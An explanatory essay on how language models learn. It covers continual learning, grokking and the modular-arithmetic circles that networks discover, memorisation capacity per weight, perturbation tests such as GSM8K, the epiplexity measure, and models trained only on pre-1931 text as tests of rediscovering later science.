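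Some researchers are changing the network itself. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, also from Google, updates some parts of the network quickly and others slowly, so new information is less likely to wipe out old knowledge. Its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that HOPE probably just forgets a little less. He thinks a system that learns as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and identify the problem it was facing.

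Distillation may also reduce forgetting. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a method in which a model with a demonstration in its prompt teaches a copy without one. The copy writes its own attempts and learns from the teacher's probabilities, as in Qwen3. Ordinary fine-tuning often makes a model worse at skills it learned earlier, but the copy learned several skills one after another without this loss. People still chose the skills and supplied the demonstrations.

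Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning. Hassabis still listed it as unsolved in April, and no published result from later in the year shows a leading model building up new expertise in its weights over months of use. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that users will eventually see no difference between larger systems with more context and systems that learn. He may be right for many jobs, since a system with good notes can keep track of details such as one supplier's invoices needing a second signature.

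The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that if the problem were solved, safety tests done before release might no longer apply, because the model would keep changing. Researchers are only starting to measure what such a model would gain. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that people in the field talk about how smart agents are but not about how much they learn. Most benchmarks give a system each task once and start it fresh for the next, so anything a model learned from the first hundred tasks would not improve its score on the rest.

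## Does deriving knowledge beat memorising it?

A student network may learn its teacher's answers or a method for producing them. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction for people in *Truly Part Of You* (2007). He advised readers to ask about anything they believe, "How would I regenerate the thought if it were deleted?" and then to imagine also losing the knowledge they would use to regenerate it.

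According to *Truly Part Of You*, people can improve a thought as they learn more only if they have its source. For example, someone who has copied a device for counting sheep without understanding it might later see a plant that drops a seed whenever a bird passes. The device's inventor would realise that the plant could do part of the counting, but the copier wouldn't.

### A table and a rule

Branwen's example of addition shows how much less information a method can require than a table of answers. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and their sums run from 200 to 1,998. Storing each sum as a separate fact takes about 10.8 bits, or 8.8 million bits for the whole table. The method children learn needs only the 100 sums of two single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and an instruction for carrying. These sums take about 425 bits, and the instruction might take a few hundred more.

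Suppose somebody erases 347 + 485 from the addition table. The answer can't be recovered from the other entries if they are treated as separate facts. A person who knows the method adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, carries 1, and repeats the process for the remaining columns to reach 832. If she has also forgotten 7 + 5, she can count up five from 7. If she has forgotten how to count too, she can't recover the answer, because she has to derive it from something she still knows.

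Forgetting can do more damage to the method than to the table. Losing one entry from the table spoils one sum, but losing the digit sum 7 + 5 spoils 25,920 of them, unless the learner can work it out again. A commenter on *Truly Part Of You* noticed this in his own thinking. He learned as little as possible by rote, so his knowledge was heavily compressed, and losing random pieces would soon make the rest unrecoverable.

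Some facts can't be derived and have to be memorised. A reader in the discussion *SEQ RERUN Truly Part Of You* points out that you can work out that the heavier of two objects moving at the same speed has more kinetic energy, but you can't work out a stranger's given name. Birthdays are similar. Each takes about 8.5 bits to store, so a million of them take 8.5 million bits, nearly as much as the addition table, and compression can't reduce that by much.

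### From storing to deriving

Neural networks can memorise a table of answers first and learn the rule behind it later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) showed this with arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Their clock had 97 hours. In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on half of the division table and had to fill in the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network couldn't tell from the symbols that 5 comes after 4.

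The network got nearly all the training questions right within 1,000 steps. On the half of the table it hadn't trained on, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues call this delayed improvement grokking. Anyone who stopped training at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

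The network needed much longer to learn the rule when it had less data. In another task, rearranging five objects, the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, and in that range each percentage point removed increased the typical training time by 40 to 50%. Training on 25% would therefore take roughly six times as long as training on 30%. For some rules, such as x³ + xy² + y on the 97-hour clock, the networks only memorised the entries they trained on within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

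### The rule inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table for a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. The network represented each number as an angle on a circle. Adding two angles gives the angle for the sum, and sums past 113 wrap around correctly because a full turn returns to the start.

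The network used five circles at once. On circle k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, and a candidate answer c receives the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is 1 when c is the right answer. One circle isn't enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as well. On circle 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network also used circles 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

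Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five circles made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better. They then used the same method on earlier versions of the network to follow its progress over thousands of epochs, or passes through the training data:

- Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training examples and made no use of the circles.
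- From 1,400 to 9,400, it came to rely on the circles more and more for the training examples, but its error on new ones hardly changed.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its error on new examples suddenly fell.

The sudden success therefore came after a long period of gradual learning that didn't show in the test scores. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change mainly to weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The circles need smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours them. In their experiments, networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar pressure. Power and colleagues did see grokking without weight decay, perhaps because they trained on small random batches, whose noise can have a similar effect.

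*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how the circles arise in even simpler networks. It describes the process as a lottery, in which the random starting weights give some circles an advantage that training then increases.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the change in Nanda's network a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. That description is fair for the one clock the network was trained on. But the network would need new training for a clock with 127 hours, whereas a person who understood the circles could adjust them immediately. The network also fails Yudkowsky's second question. It can regenerate a forgotten sum, but if somebody deleted the circles, only more training could bring them back.

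### How much do language models memorise?

It is harder to tell what a language model has memorised from what it can derive. A model that writes out all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored them or calculated them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference with compression, comparing the trained model with a reference model that has learned the general patterns of the language. If a passage takes 200 bits to store with the reference model's help and 150 with the trained model's, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it.

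To measure how much a model can memorise, researchers trained small transformers on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits of information. A network with 6.9 million weights stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences, even when it was trained on more. Across all the networks, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier estimated 2 bits per weight using invented facts. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain, by their estimate.

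Morris and colleagues then trained networks on real web text. When there was more text than a network could store, it stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones. With enough text, it completed passages from its training data no more often than passages outside it. Reproducing a training passage therefore does not prove that a network memorised it. But Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates. Without that step, training data may contain thousands of copies of a famous speech, and a network can memorise the speech even if it lacks the capacity to memorise most of the data.

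The smallest of the original Llama 3 models has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, it can hold about 29 billion bits. Chinchilla's prediction error is 2.8 bits per token, so if Llama's is similar, the model could store about 10 billion tokens exactly, or 0.07% of its training text. For DeepSeek-AI's model, with 1.6 trillion weights and 33 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives about 6%. These figures are rough, because Morris and colleagues only tested networks with at most 20 million weights. The figures suggest that a language model has to generalise to do well on most of its text, but that the largest models can still memorise a great deal.

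Branwen argued that networks learn rules because the rule takes less space than the table. That fits these results, but it doesn't fully explain grokking. Half of the 97-hour division table takes about 31,000 bits, and Power and colleagues' network had about 400,000 weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a much lower capacity for its own small transformers, about 0.78 bits per weight. Even at that rate, Power's network could have stored the training examples ten times over, yet it went on to learn the rule. A full memory can push a network towards general methods, but weight decay or noise in training can do the same when there is plenty of room.

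Facts that can't be derived from a rule take up space in a model however well it is trained. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models by testing how many obscure facts they can reproduce. Karpathy's small cognitive core would do badly on such a test unless it could look things up.

### Changing a familiar problem

If a system has only memorised the answers to a kind of problem, it should make mistakes when the problem changes slightly. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. In base 9, 35 + 46 is 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine and two ones. GPT-4 was nearly always right in base 10 but made many mistakes in base 9, though the procedure is the same. Most people would also do worse in base 9, so the mistakes could come from a lack of practice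 or a lack of understanding.

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple rewrote problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Changing only the numbers lowered the scores of the models they tested. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered them much more, by about 65% in the worst case. One problem asked how many kiwis a boy had picked over three days and mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

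A model that subtracts the small kiwis can do arithmetic. It has probably learned from thousands of school problems to use every number in the question, so it does this even when a number is irrelevant. The models tested are now old, and RL on mathematics has since made leading systems far more reliable. The tests are still useful because they can expose a bad shortcut that a high score on the original problems would hide.

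### Knowledge that takes time to work out

Deriving an answer can take a lot of computation, which the addition example doesn't show because adding two numbers takes only a few steps. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine which moves are best, but nobody can work through all the possible games to find those moves. AlphaZero started with those rules and a short learning program, and ended up with megabytes of useful weights.

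This is puzzling under the two standard mathematical theories of information. In both, running a fixed program can't produce more information than the program and its input already contained, apart from a small constant. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that these theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose a measure for observers with limited time. Given some data X and a time limit, they consider every program P that can calculate the probability of the data within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

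length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the data's epiplexity and the second its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure an observer can learn, and entropy measures what still looks random.

The addition table has an epiplexity of perhaps 1,000 bits, the length of a program for adding, and almost no entropy. A list of a million birthdays has almost no epiplexity and 8.5 million bits of entropy, because the best program can only treat every day as equally likely. The epiplexity of a list of the best chess moves depends on how much computing time the observer has. With unlimited time, a short program could find every move by working through all possible games. With a second per move, a good program has to contain patterns and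 judgements, such as those in AlphaZero's weights, that follow from the rules but would take too long to derive.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each either 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Language models saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The result depended on the rule:

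| Rule | What the models learned | Epiplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Almost perfect prediction, very quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Nothing useful | Low | High |
| 54 | Steady improvement with more training | High | Medium |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the flips cancel out and the row has simply moved 48 places. Rule 30 produces output that looks random. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that a model can learn to follow, even though the rule doesn't specify them. Running this eight-entry rule therefore creates a large amount of learnable structure.

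Rule 30 looks random only to a model that must predict the last row without working out the rows in between. A person could get the right answer by applying the rule's eight-entry table to each of the 64 cells, 48 times, which takes 3,072 simple steps. A language model that writes out the intermediate rows could do the same. So what a model can learn depends on whether it has time to reason.

The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders. When the moves came first, the model only had to follow them to predict the final position. When the final position came first, the model had to work out how the players might have reached it. The second order was harder to predict, but the models learned more structure from it. This fits Yudkowsky's point that a text can be harder to predict than to write, and suggests that a model can learn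 something from the extra work.

Epiplexity doesn't measure whether any of this structure is useful. A model might learn a great deal about rule 54 that helps with nothing else.

### Models that have read only old texts

A modern model may seem to derive an idea that it has actually read. To rule this out, researchers can train a model only on old texts and ask it for something people discovered later. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford described such a model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Its makers released it under an open licence, so other researchers can run their own tests (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

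Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from The New York Times and measured how well it predicted the words. Its error rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is only a rough measure of how well it can foresee the future, because the error also depends on specific names and words. A description of the 1960s may contain "Kennedy" or "astronaut", and a model could expect a rocket to the Moon without being able to guess the names of its crew.

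They also tested whether versions of the model could write programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. The prompt contained some example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct solutions were either one line long or small changes to an example.

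In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts, a model could also make a one-character change by chance. A function that takes more than one change to reverse would be a better test.

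Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on general tests, but leaving out questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the difference. On basic language and number tasks, the two were similar. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from poorly transcribed scans. In a separate experiment, a model trained on old texts transcribed by standard scanning software learned only 30% as much as it did from human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

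Training a model only on old texts doesn't make it more knowledgeable about the past. *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests published in September, measures how well models represent earlier periods. The basic version of talkie was best at judging which of several answers was likely for the time. But when models had to write their own answers, its chat version scored 23 on knowledge, compared with 98 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The modern model is probably much larger and trained on far more text, including later work by historians. Talkie did slightly better on how authentic its writing seemed.

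### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Levine and colleagues mention a harder test, suggested by Hassabis, of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Much of what Einstein needed was already in print. Mathematicians had described curved spaces in the 19th century, and Einstein had published his idea that, in a small enough region, gravity can't be told apart from acceleration. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts.

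The model could use that last fact to check its work. General relativity predicts an extra turn of about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds a century. The model would have to remember the mathematics, the physics and the observations, and then derive a theory that none of its sources contained. Doing so would be much stronger evidence of a new concept than another proof of an existing conjecture.

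Talkie is unsuitable for the test because its training texts discuss relativity. Its makers suggest testing it on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model whose training text ends two years before Einstein completed general relativity. Michael Hla built a model called Machina Mirabilis to see whether one trained on text from before 1900 could work out quantum mechanics. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, it has 3.3 billion weights and trained on roughly 22 billion tokens, about a twelfth as much text as talkie. If a model that small fails, nobody can tell whether it lacked an essential ability or just needed more training.

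Later text can also get into the training data by accident. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or an old book may have a modern introduction. Even one footnote about curved spacetime could invalidate the relativity test. Levine and colleagues used software to find and remove documents containing later text, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed.

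Researchers can also leak the answer because they already know it. If they ask the model whether gravity might be a curvature of space, they give away the most important idea. If the model writes 10,000 theories and they pick the one most like Einstein's, they have relied heavily on their own knowledge to find it. In a fair test, they would choose among the theories using only evidence available in 1911, such as Mercury's orbit.

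Turning an old-text model into a chatbot can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues began with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude models to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. RL on automatically checked maths problems would introduce far fewer modern ideas, if people chose only problems known at the time. Nobody has yet published a large-scale experiment of this kind. One could help separate the effects of text prediction from those of trial and error, because the model couldn't have read about later discoveries.

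The amount of training text is another limit. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than 1% of what DeepSeek-AI used for its larger model. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026 and thought they could eventually collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to match the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so its failure to discover relativity would be little evidence about what those systems can do. A success would be very hard to dismiss if the researchers had kept later knowledge out of the training data.

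### New truths and new mistakes

Researchers can also test modern models on discoveries made after their training data ends. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) does this for materials science and gene regulation, and counts a discovery only when a model produces exactly the right result. It relates success to the monofact rate, which is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

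Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many species they have missed. If 200 of 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, about one in five further sightings will probably be of a species not yet on the list. In the same way, if many facts appear only once in a model's training data, many more probably don't appear at all. A well-calibrated model then has to give some probability to statements that aren't in that data.

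Some of those statements will be true and others false. Suppose a model makes such a statement in 20% of its answers, and one in five of them is true. It then makes a discovery in 4% of its answers and a mistake in 16%. If it only repeated what it had read, it would make neither. The paper calls this trade-off an exchange rate between discovery and hallucination, the usual term for a model confidently making things up. A checker can greatly improve the trade-off by discarding false statements, which may be one reason models have made more discoveries in mathematics than in fields where every check requires an experiment.

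### When to store and when to derive

Deriving is better when one rule covers many cases, especially if the rule may change. A shop with 10,000 printed price labels has to replace them all when the sales tax goes up, while a till that calculates the tax needs one new number. A learner with a rule can also answer questions nobody has asked before. Yudkowsky's advice is most useful here, because a learner who knows where a rule came from can tell when it no longer applies.

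Memory is better for names, dates and measurements, and for results that took a long time to obtain. AlphaGo Zero would have played far worse if its network hadn't stored what earlier searches had found.

Memory also makes long derivations more reliable. In the earlier example of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, a learner who remembers a checked result for the first 90 has only ten left, which raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. And a rule can correct a faulty memory. Someone who remembers 347 + 485 as 822 can add the numbers again and find the mistake.

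Language models do both, but while their weights stay frozen, they can't turn what they have derived into lasting memory.
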